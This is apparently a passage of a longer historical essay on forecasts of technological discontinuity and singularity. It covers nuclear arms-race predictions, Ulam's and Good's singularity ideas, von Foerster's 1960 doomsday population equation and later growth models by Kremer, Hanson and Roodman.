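| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Energy per kilogram of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one such jump. On average, these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of a trend's progress, and the chance of one occurring in a given trend was about one in a thousand per year.

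These rates are too high for technology in general. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers began with about 90 suggestions of possible jumps from friends, readers and people answering a bounty, then chose the measures most likely to show one among those they could find data for. They call the result a loose upper limit. They may still have missed jumps in some trends, because they searched only part of the period.

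Whether an advance counts as a discontinuity also depends on the trend assumed before it. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing at a steady percentage rate. But the earlier growth of British warships fits a hyperbola, and on that curve AI Impacts puts the ship only 11 or 13 years early. The atomic bomb is a discontinuity on any reasonable trend, because chemical explosives had improved too slowly for any such curve to come close to it.

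An invention can score high without changing much. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the previous trend in the height of the tallest structure, further ahead than the bomb was on its own trend, because the record had risen so little in the more than four thousand years since the pyramids. The researchers did not count that figure among the clear breaks. Penicillin produced no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling quickly before doctors could use it widely.

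## How people judged the bomb, and the first talk of a singularity, 1945–1965

Before anyone had used the atomic bomb, some of the scientists who built it believed that nations could not safely go on as they were. By 1958 a similar idea about technology as a whole had been named the "singularity", and by 1965 there was a new version based on intelligent machines. Many forecasts from these 20 years are specific enough to check.

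### Forecasts of an arms race

On 11 June 1945, eight weeks before the attack on Hiroshima, seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory warned the American government that secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, because physicists elsewhere knew the basic facts. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw even. It also argued that a larger stock of bombs would not make the country safe, because a weaker enemy might strike first out of fear.

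The Franck Report predicted that within ten years an attacker with ten tons of bomb material could destroy at least 500 square miles. Without an international agreement, the only defence it could suggest was to scatter industry and city populations until no area of that size was worth attacking. To improve the chances of agreement, it proposed showing the bomb to other nations on a desert or barren island before using it on Japan. The report called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, but a military censor changed "million" to "thousand". The censor's figure was closer, since a German V-2 rocket carried about a ton of explosive and the Hiroshima bomb equalled about 13,000 tons.

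After the war, many scientists saw world government as the only safe answer to the bomb. Albert Einstein argued that war was inevitable as long as sovereign nations had great power, and he wanted the United States to entrust the secret of the bomb to a world government, as Time reported in *Einstein on Politics*. In the essay collection *One World or None* (1946), Philip Morrison, a physicist who had inspected Hiroshima, imagined one bomb killing about 300,000 people in Manhattan and warned that future bombs would come in hundreds or thousands.

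In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the strategist Bernard Brodie instead assumed that sovereign states would remain, and wrote that the main purpose of armed forces must now be to avert wars rather than win them. If 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy an enemy's economy, owning 6,000 would bring little advantage. Franck and colleagues had worried that the weaker side would attack out of fear, but Brodie thought that a country able to strike back would probably not be attacked.

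### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The American plan to prevent an arms race began with the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would control uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Nations would keep only the harmless activities. According to the report, inspectors alone could not catch a government determined to cheat.

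Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added penalties that no state could veto, and under his plan the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing ones first. The Soviet government did not want foreign inspectors or an authority in which its opponents would have a majority, and the Americans would not disarm on trust. In December the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

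Better terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945, and his spies had already supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

In his *Open Letter to the United Nations*, Bohr (1950) blamed the failure of the talks on a lack of confidence between the powers. In 1944 he had urged President Roosevelt to raise the question of control with America's allies before the bomb was finished, and in 1945 he had warned that a later offer might look like coercion. He now called for an "open world", in which every country would share full information about its industry and military preparations, and wanted the countries with the technical lead to make the first offer. Such openness might well have created confidence, but governments would not risk it until they trusted one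 another. The Korean War began 16 days after the date of his letter.

### Von Neumann on surviving technology

John von Neumann had helped to design the plutonium bomb and was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission when *Fortune* commissioned essays on what America would be like in 1980. The series was mostly cheerful, according to The Free Press. But von Neumann described a worldwide crisis in his essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in June 1955.

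He argued first that technology had outgrown the earth. Since the eighteenth century, industry had supplied more energy, better control and faster communication. People's reaction times and habits had hardly changed, so faster machines mostly let them work over a larger area in the same time. Expanding in this way eased the strain as long as there was room. By 1940 the countries of western Europe were too small to survive a major defeat, and by 1955 even Russia was too small. Soon, he wrote, existing nations would be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

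By this argument, steady exponential growth can cause a sudden crisis when it reaches a fixed limit. Such a crisis can occur even if technology is not speeding up, although von Neumann thought it was. If a weapon's reach doubles at a steady pace, its last doubling takes it from half the globe to all of it. The first intercontinental missile flew two years after the essay appeared.

His second argument was that no one could separate the harmful techniques from the useful ones, "the lions from the lambs". Nuclear weapons and nuclear power use the same physics, and any method for improving the climate could also serve as a weapon. Attempts to keep military science apart from open science had worked for perhaps five years at a time. A ban on a dangerous technology would have to cover the whole world, and an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled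 their conflicts.

The failure of the Baruch Plan supports him, but he set a very high standard by asking for a complete and permanent ban. Governments have since agreed on narrower limits, such as the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. These limits reduced some of the danger without restricting the underlying science.

Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war. A month later, the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955) also favored abolishing it and warned of "universal death." But von Neumann doubted that fear of destruction would be enough to end war, because the revulsion after the First World War had lasted only 20 years. "For progress there is no cure," he concluded. Safety could only be relative, and would depend on a long series of small, correct decisions. He added that people's first guesses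 about the political effects of a new technology were usually wrong, which is a mild form of the prediction horizon.

His technical forecasts were uneven. He thought energy might be free within a few decades and people would probably be intervening in the climate on a huge scale. He was right that computers would take over much of industrial control and planning. In another article, *Defense in Atomic War*, von Neumann estimated that computer capacity had nearly doubled every year since 1945. That was faster than the growth in the bomb's energy per kilogram, yet the *Fortune* essay treated computers as tools and did not suggest that they might outthink people.

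### The "essential singularity"

The word "singularity" comes from *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend. Ulam recalled von Neumann's worry that civilisation might one day stop valuing abstract science. He then mentioned a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that these gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

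This single undated sentence, in Ulam's words, is weak evidence of what von Neumann believed. It does not make clear which of them chose the phrase. In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) said he had written the first draft of the obituary in haste. The sentence gives no date for the singularity, no measurement and no cause beyond technology in general. Henry Adams had gone further half a century earlier.

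If the two mathematicians meant "essential singularity" precisely, the phrase suggests a point near which history could go almost anywhere, so it fits the prediction horizon better than runaway growth. The function e^(1/x), for example, has an essential singularity at x = 0. As x approaches zero from the positive side, the function grows without limit, but from the negative side it shrinks toward zero. When x can be complex, the function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number, however near x stays to zero.

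Ulam also wrote that von Neumann had predicted events before and during the Second World War with remarkable accuracy, but then wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately. Ulam suspected that von Neumann's view of history was too purely rational, perhaps because of his work on game theory, the mathematics of strategy.

### Good's machine that designs machines

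Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary technical progress, not superhuman intelligence. The idea of machines overtaking people had a separate origin. According to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers and take control, and I. J. Good described a self-improving machine in 1959.

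Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, gave the best-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
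4. Those machines could design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

This gave the idea of a singularity a mechanism that von Neumann's essay had lacked. He had argued that faster technology spread outwards instead of shortening every process because of slow human reactions and habits. If machines did the designing, these would no longer limit the speed of invention.

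The third step follows from the first two, but whether there is an explosion also depends on how large each improvement is and how long it takes. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better. If every design takes a year, ability grows exponentially. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, an unlimited number of designs fit into ten years, and growth is hyperbolic. But if progress becomes harder, so that the gains shrink from 10 per cent to 5, 2.5 and so on, the machines never become more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

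Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

### What happened afterwards

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Other nations overcome the American lead in 3–4 years (Franck and colleagues) | First Soviet test after 4 years |
| Other nations draw even in 8–10 years (Franck and colleagues) | Soviet stockpile passed the American one in the late 1970s |
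| Perhaps 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 (President Kennedy, 1963) | 9 in 2026 |
| Energy perhaps free within a few decades (von Neumann) | Nuclear power supplied about 9% of the world's electricity in 2024 |

The arms race went much as the scientists had feared. The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. After the Cold War it fell by more than four-fifths, to an estimated 12,187 in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. The fall may be over. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimated that the number available for use had risen by about 130 in a year, to 9,745. New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

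Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, but there have been several close calls. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of its arming sequence before a single switch stopped it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine harassed by American ships considered firing a nuclear torpedo. By later accounts, a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

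Nuclear power disappointed its supporters. Its share of world electricity peaked at about 17 per cent in the 1990s. Fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear power, so even free uranium would not have made electricity free. Most of the cost is in building the reactor, which became more expensive over time in many countries, partly because of safety rules.

### Did the bomb change the course of history?

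The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the great powers would have avoided another world war even without the bomb. In his view, the Second World War had already shown them how terrible such a war would be, and both superpowers were fairly content with their position after it. He compared nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and conventional war to jumping from a fifth-floor one, since people who value their lives will do neither. He accepted that nuclear weapons had influenced defence budgets and public debate.

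If Mueller is right, one of the largest jumps ever measured in a technology left international politics roughly where it would have been anyway. The fire raids on Japan partly support him, because they showed that air forces could destroy cities without nuclear weapons. But the memory of the First World War had not prevented the Second. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, replied to Mueller in 1988 that leaders can hope to win a conventional war with bearable losses, whereas nuclear weapons could destroy both sides however the fighting went. Unlike conventional bombers, nuclear weapons also made it possible for a false alarm to lead to the destruction of whole countries within hours, even if nobody wanted war.

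The opposite reading is that humanity has been lucky. If the chance of nuclear war were 0.1 per cent a year, the probability of eighty-one years without one would be 92 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it would be 19 per cent. The outcome is nearly five times as likely under the lower risk, but 19 per cent is too large a chance to rule out the higher one.

Some philosophers go further and argue that survival is no evidence of safety. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone alive to ask about the risk will find that there has been no war, however high the risk was. On this view, the ratio of five to one falls to one to one. Others reply that survival can still be evidence, just as a prisoner who survives a firing squad has reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss.

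The objection is also weaker if many people would have survived a nuclear war. If a war would have left half as many people to look back on it as peace did, peaceful decades still favour the lower risk by about three to one, even on the philosophers' reasoning. Near-accidents are more informative than the absence of war because survivors can count them, but nobody knows how many would have led to war if one officer had decided differently.

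## The 1960 equation that dated infinite population to November 2026

Ulam gave no date for the singularity he mentioned in 1958. Two years later, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published an equation for world population in *Doomsday*. They calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had since the time of Christ. World population stayed close to their curve for more than 30 years and then fell far below it.

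### People as allies

Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their number rises, and the population levels off along a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that crowding might instead speed growth among creatures that communicate. People form coalitions, and a large enough coalition is like a single player in a game against nature, so each additional person makes the others safer instead of leaving them with less food.

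They used "productivity" to mean births minus deaths per person per year, not output per worker, and assumed that it rises with the number of people, N:

productivity = a₀N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants to be estimated from the data. Multiplying by N gives the growth of the whole population:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

Dividing both sides by N^(1 + 1/k) and integrating gives N^(−1/k) = (a₀/k)(t₀ − t), where t₀ is the date at which the right-hand side reaches zero. Solving for N gives:

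N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K = (k/a₀)^k

At t₀ the formula divides by zero, and the population is infinite.

To find the constants, they fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population from sources such as encyclopedias, almanacs and United Nations reports:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. The exponent is so close to 1 that the percentage growth rate is almost proportional to the population, as in the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth. In 1900, 127 years before the date of infinite population, the next doubling should have taken about 64 years according to the equation.

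The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the choice of day was a joke. Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026) explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

Two of the paper's other numbers do not follow from its formulas, though neither error affects the curve. With these values of K and k, a₀ should be about 4.3 × 10⁻¹², but the paper gives 5.5 × 10⁻¹². The paper also gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the remaining time, but the formula gives 0.503.

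Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that they had to extrapolate only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. That figure is a percentage of the years since the year 1. Over the extrapolated years, their equation took population from under 3 billion to infinity.

### The equation against the record

The table's actual figures up to 1990 come from economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Each growth rate is an average for roughly the following ten years.

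| Year | Equation, billions | Actual, billions | Equation, growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.1 | 4.6% | 1.3% |

In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in the same journal. The world did have more people than the equation predicted in those years, about 12 per cent more in 1980.

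But the growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s, and during the 1970s it fell below the rate the equation required. The population stayed above the equation's prediction for about another 20 years only because it had earlier grown faster than predicted. Anyone who checked the growth rate in 1987 instead of the total could have seen that the equation was failing.

Sources differ slightly on when the curve overtook the real population. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) says the two began to diverge in 1993, while Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* puts the population still ahead of the curve in 1994. The published constants give a curve within about 1 per cent of the real population in both years.

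### The demographers' objections

*Science* printed two batches of letters about the paper in 1961. Demographers, including Ansley Coale of Princeton, rejected the prediction. According to Kosmo, they mainly objected that the doubling time cannot keep shrinking, because pregnancy alone takes nine months.

Biology would have stopped the population from following the equation well before the last nine months. The highest recorded national birth rates are around 5 per cent of the population a year. Even if nobody had died, a world with that birth rate would have grown more slowly than the equation required after about 2007. This limit rules out an infinite population, but it does not explain why growth began to fall behind the equation in the 1970s.

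Von Foerster and colleagues replied in April 1962 with "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". To project is to work out what follows if a trend continues, while to forecast is to claim that it will continue. The original paper's subtitle had already made infinite population conditional on growth continuing as before, and Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not believe population would become infinite.

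This defence works for the infinite population but not for the authors' forecast, made "with considerable confidence", that technology would keep feeding the growing population for at least three more generations. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". Their equation gives about 60 trillion people one day before the population becomes infinite, with roughly two square metres of land each.

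To prevent this, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. In 1960 it would have had to cut the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. One suggestion they mentioned was a heavy tax on larger families.

### Kremer's theory of people and ideas

Kremer offered an economic explanation of why a population's growth rate might be proportional to its size. Like Thomas Malthus, he assumed that population grows until income per person falls to the level at which births equal deaths. He also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. A larger population therefore has more ideas, and everyone can benefit from them, because inventing an idea takes no more work if a billion people use it than if a thousand do.

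The result follows in four steps:

1. With a fixed amount of land, output is Apᵅ, where A is the level of technology and p is the population. The exponent α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before.
2. Income per person is therefore Apᵅ⁻¹. If it always returns to the same level, the population must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. With α = 2/3, for example, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.
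3. If each person adds g to the growth rate of technology, p people make it grow at the rate gp.
4. The population therefore grows at the rate gp/(1 − α), which is proportional to p.

This is von Foerster's equation with k = 1. Kremer tested it on world population since one million BC and found that the annual growth rate was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. Von Foerster's K implies 0.56 points if the exponent is rounded to 1. The two results are not independent, because both rely on estimates of the same population history.

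The early figures, such as Kremer's 4 million people in 10,000 BC, are very uncertain estimates. He pointed out that random errors would tend to hide the relationship between population and its growth rate rather than create it, because an estimate that is too low makes the next period's growth look too fast. He also acknowledged that a suitable exponential function of the date could fit growth rates as well as population did. With only one world history to study, it is hard to separate the effect of having more people from the effect of anything else that grew at the same time.

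### Regions cut off after the ice age

Kremer therefore compared regions that had developed separately. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded land bridges, which left several regions with almost no contact with one another until after 1500. If they all began with similar technology and population density, the largest region had the most people and should have advanced fastest.

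| Region | Land, million km² | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |

According to Kremer, larger regions had more advanced technology in 1500. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while the people of mainland Australia were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, with only about 680 square kilometres of land, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off.

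If technology were unrelated to initial population, the four inhabited regions would have had a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order. Adding Flinders Island lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

The test is ingenious, but four or five regions are too few to show that population was the cause. Larger land masses also had more kinds of plants and animals that people could domesticate, and the geographer Jared Diamond later used this difference to explain much the same ranking.

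The model also predicts the ranking of regions by population density better than the densities themselves. To match the actual density of Europe, Asia and Africa, the model must assume that each person adds more than six times as much to growth as in Kremer's regressions on world population. Even then, the model predicts only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the actual figure. Kremer suggested possible reasons for the mismatch, including that the population estimate for 10,000 BC might be too low.

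If the growth rate of technology were proportional to population, it should have roughly doubled between 1950 and 1990, but total factor productivity in the leading economies did not accelerate. The economist Charles Jones proposed that the same number of researchers produces a smaller percentage improvement as technology advances. Kremer showed that his own model could include this effect and still fit most of population history, provided total research grew at least in proportion to population.

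### When growth was hyperbolic

Von Foerster and colleagues believed that one law of population growth had applied for two thousand years. They wrote that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Elizabeth I to within 110.

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) tested the equation on population estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023. He plotted 1/N instead of the population N. When growth is hyperbolic with an exponent of 1, this graph is a straight line that reaches zero on the date of the singularity. A straight line is easier to judge by eye than a steeply rising curve.

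| Period | Growth | Date of infinite population if it had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–3000 BC | Exponential, doubling about every 1,900 years | None |
| 3000 BC–1700 | Faster than exponential | 3130 |
| 1700–2000 | Hyperbolic, or very nearly so | 2030 |
| After 2000 | Slower than hyperbolic | None |

On these estimates, Charlemagne and Elizabeth would have misdated infinite population by more than a thousand years. Around 1700 the growth rate at a given population roughly quadrupled, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier curve. If growth had continued as before, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people. The hyperbola fits well for only about three centuries, in which population rose roughly tenfold.

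The singular date is also less certain than the original margin of error suggests. Yakovenko reports that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried singular dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 with data up to 2000, and that all three gave decent fits with slightly different exponents.

Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, partly because carbon dioxide in the air rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000. Coal is a plausible cause of later growth but not of the change around 1700, because even Britain used very little steam power in 1760, and most of the world's people lived in Asia, where industry arrived much later.

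His forecast is weaker than his account of the past. He replaced the infinity with a smooth peak centred on the same date, which gives a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The fit cannot show that there will be a peak, because he chose a formula that has one. The world had about 8.3 billion people in November 2026, already above that maximum, though he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than those of the United Nations.

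*Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model* (Zaccone and Trachenko, 2025) uses a different formula, in which growth changed from faster than exponential to slower than exponential around 1970. That date is 30 years before Yakovenko's break, but it agrees better with the growth rates in the first table. If the pre-1970 curve had continued, it would have become infinite around 2053.

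### Falling birth rates

A change that demographers call the demographic transition ended the acceleration. Death rates fall first, especially among children, while parents keep having as many babies as before, so the population grows faster. Later, birth rates fall too and growth slows.

According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at a research institute near Vienna, told the news agency APA that the rapid population growth of recent centuries came mainly from falling mortality. Growth could not continue at the same pace once most children survived. If three in ten children die before growing up, saving all of them raises the number of future parents by more than 40 per cent, but that increase can happen only once.

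The average woman had about five children in the early 1960s and has a little over two today. Kremer's model includes a similar fall. As technology improves faster, population eventually cannot grow quickly enough to keep income down. People become richer, and above a certain income they have fewer children. Crowding and hunger do not cause this slowdown in population growth.

Income is only part of the explanation, since birth rates have fallen quickly in some fairly poor countries, such as Bangladesh. Contraception, schooling for girls and the move to towns also contributed.

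According to Origo, the world's birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960, the cut that von Foerster and colleagues wanted. Ediev observed that people seem to have a built-in peoplo-stat, since people almost everywhere tell surveyors that they want about two children. Governments also intervened, most harshly in China, where the one-child policy began in 1980, but birth rates fell in most countries without such force.

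On Kremer's figures, world population doubled from its 1650 level in about 180 years, then again in about 105 years and again in about 40. The third doubling ended around 1979, and the fourth was still incomplete almost 48 years later, in November 2026.

More people may still produce more technology. Ediev thinks the equation may have captured a real feedback between population and knowledge. In Kremer's model, people produce ideas, and ideas support more people. The second effect ended when families stopped using higher incomes to have more children. Economists have since asked whether output could keep accelerating without that effect.

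The economist Javier Birchenall argued in *Science* in 2026 that von Foerster's mathematics was sound but that he had mistaken a temporary pattern for a universal law. Birchenall warned against making the same mistake with falling birth rates and with forecasts about artificial intelligence. As a parody, he extended Japan's natural decrease of 0.77 per cent a year to the whole world and, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung, calculated that the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. At a steady 0.77 per cent, however, a population of 8.3 billion would take almost 3,000 years to fall to one, so that date is too early.

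### 13 November 2026

Kosmo estimated that about 8.3 billion people were alive on the day itself. The equation had given 179 billion for a year earlier. The United Nations projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline.

The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, held a "Doomsday Conference" there on 12 and 13 November. Researchers met in the Palais Springer Rothschild to discuss threats ranging from antibiotic resistance to superintelligent computers, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong*. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk, argued that societies rarely collapse from a single cause.

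The participants also debated whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it. Warnings about acid rain and the ozone layer led governments to limit the pollution responsible. But frightening predictions can draw attention to a technology's power, and some people fear that warnings about artificial intelligence are attracting investment in it.

Von Foerster's warning drew attention to population growth, but there is little sign that it caused the fall in birth rates. Parents in most countries chose smaller families for reasons of their own, and the heavy tax on a third child never became common.

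## One accelerating curve or a few sudden steps: models of economic history, 2000–2020

World population fell below von Foerster's curve when families became smaller, but output can keep accelerating without more births if each person produces more. Later modellers therefore studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Some concluded that its growth has sped up along a single curve for thousands of years. Others think the growth rate held steady for long periods and jumped a few times, most recently with industrialization.

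Both sides use much the same estimates of past output. Nobody recorded output in ancient times, and most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so researchers usually estimate early output by multiplying a guess at population by a rough income per head. The early estimates therefore mainly reflect changes in population.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) treated world output as a series of growth modes, long periods that each have their own steady growth rate. In the revision of May 2000, Hanson used 54 estimates going back to two million BC. Most came from the economist Brad De Long, but Hanson replaced the oldest with genetic estimates, which suggest about 10,000 people were alive two million years ago. For comparison, he added the growth of the largest animal brains.

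| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

The last row looks wrong at first, because world output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In his model, a new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy and takes over gradually or suddenly depending on a constant, a:

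output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one. If a is 1, total output is their sum. If a is large, total output is close to that of the larger mode, so growth changes speed abruptly. If a is close to zero, the transition takes a very long time. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the shift to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and at 0.094 for the shift to industry, which helped farming as much as it displaced it. On this estimate the world was still in the middle of the industrial transition in 2000.

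He predicted the next mode by assuming it would resemble the earlier ones in two respects. First, it would grow faster than industry by one of the three ratios in the table. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by these ratios gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At 2.3 weeks, output would grow almost seven-million-fold in a year.

Second, industry would last for about as many doublings of output as an earlier mode. Hunting lasted for 8.9 doublings and farming for 7.6. Industry had already lasted for 9.2, so by this count the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Brain size doubled 16 times, which would put the next mode in 2072. When Hanson counted doublings within each mode rather than in total output, he got 2067, 2075 and 2120.

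He suggested that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Organised science might have distinguished the industrial mode from earlier ones, because the number of journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. A newer count by Bornmann and colleagues weakens this argument, since it finds that the number of papers doubled only every 24.5 years until 1809.

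### Two transitions, or three with the brains

The human economy has changed growth mode only twice in Hanson's model. The third ratio compares the growth rate under hunting with that of animal brains, which Hanson admits is not obviously growth in output. He wrote in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that the causes of faster growth so far "can be counted on the fingers of one hand".

Three ratios are a very weak basis for predicting a fourth. Even if each is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution, as Hanson assumed, the fourth is as likely to fall outside the range of the first three as inside it. The forecast of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks looks precise only because the three ratios happened to lie close together.

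Hanson's forecasts for the next doubling time lie close together in only one of his two models. The other model sums four exponentials without the blending constant, and puts a growth mode with a 58-year doubling time between farming and modern industry. Its average error is 1.8 per cent, compared with 1.7 for the blended model, but its forecasts range from about 20 days to four years. Hanson gave a range of one month to four years when he announced a first version in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998).

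Hanson also fitted a hyperbola, which had an average error of 10 per cent and became infinite in 2004. This comparison favours the steps, but each of his own models has eight adjustable constants, while a simple hyperbola has two or three.

As a test, Hanson refitted both models to data ending in 1900 and used them to predict how much output would grow by 2000. The added exponentials gave a 35-fold increase, and the actual increase was 37-fold. The blended model, which he preferred, gave only 22-fold because it dated the midpoint of the industrial transition to about 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. In the abstract of the final version, from December 2000, he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

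Hanson later changed his mind about farming. In the blended model of 2000, farming took over far more abruptly than industry. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he called the data on the early eras "pretty poor" and predicted that growth had accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900.

### Roodman's curve with random shocks

David Roodman worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, went back to a single curve but added chance. Without the random part, his equation is:

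dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is gross world product, and s and B are constants. The growth rate is s·yᴮ, so growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is greater than zero. In the hyperbolic case, the solution is:

y = y₀/(1 − B·g₀·t)^(1/B)

where y₀ and g₀ are output and its growth rate at the start. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero, and output becomes infinite, after 1/(B·g₀) years. Von Foerster's curve has B very close to 1. Roodman's estimate from data since 10,000 BC is about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 per cent and the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long.

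Economic growth has been uneven, so Roodman let random shocks hit output at every moment. The shocks have lasting effects in his model. If a plague lowers output, for example, the smaller economy then grows more slowly. He ran the fitted equation thousands of times from 10,000 BC, with world output in that year estimated at $1.6 billion (4 million people at $400 a year each, in 1990 prices). In one of the first 20 runs, output exploded before 3000 BC, and in some others it had not done so by AD 5000. The median date of the explosion was 1527. Starting from actual output in 2019, he estimated the median at 2047. The 95 per cent confidence range for that median was 16 years either way.

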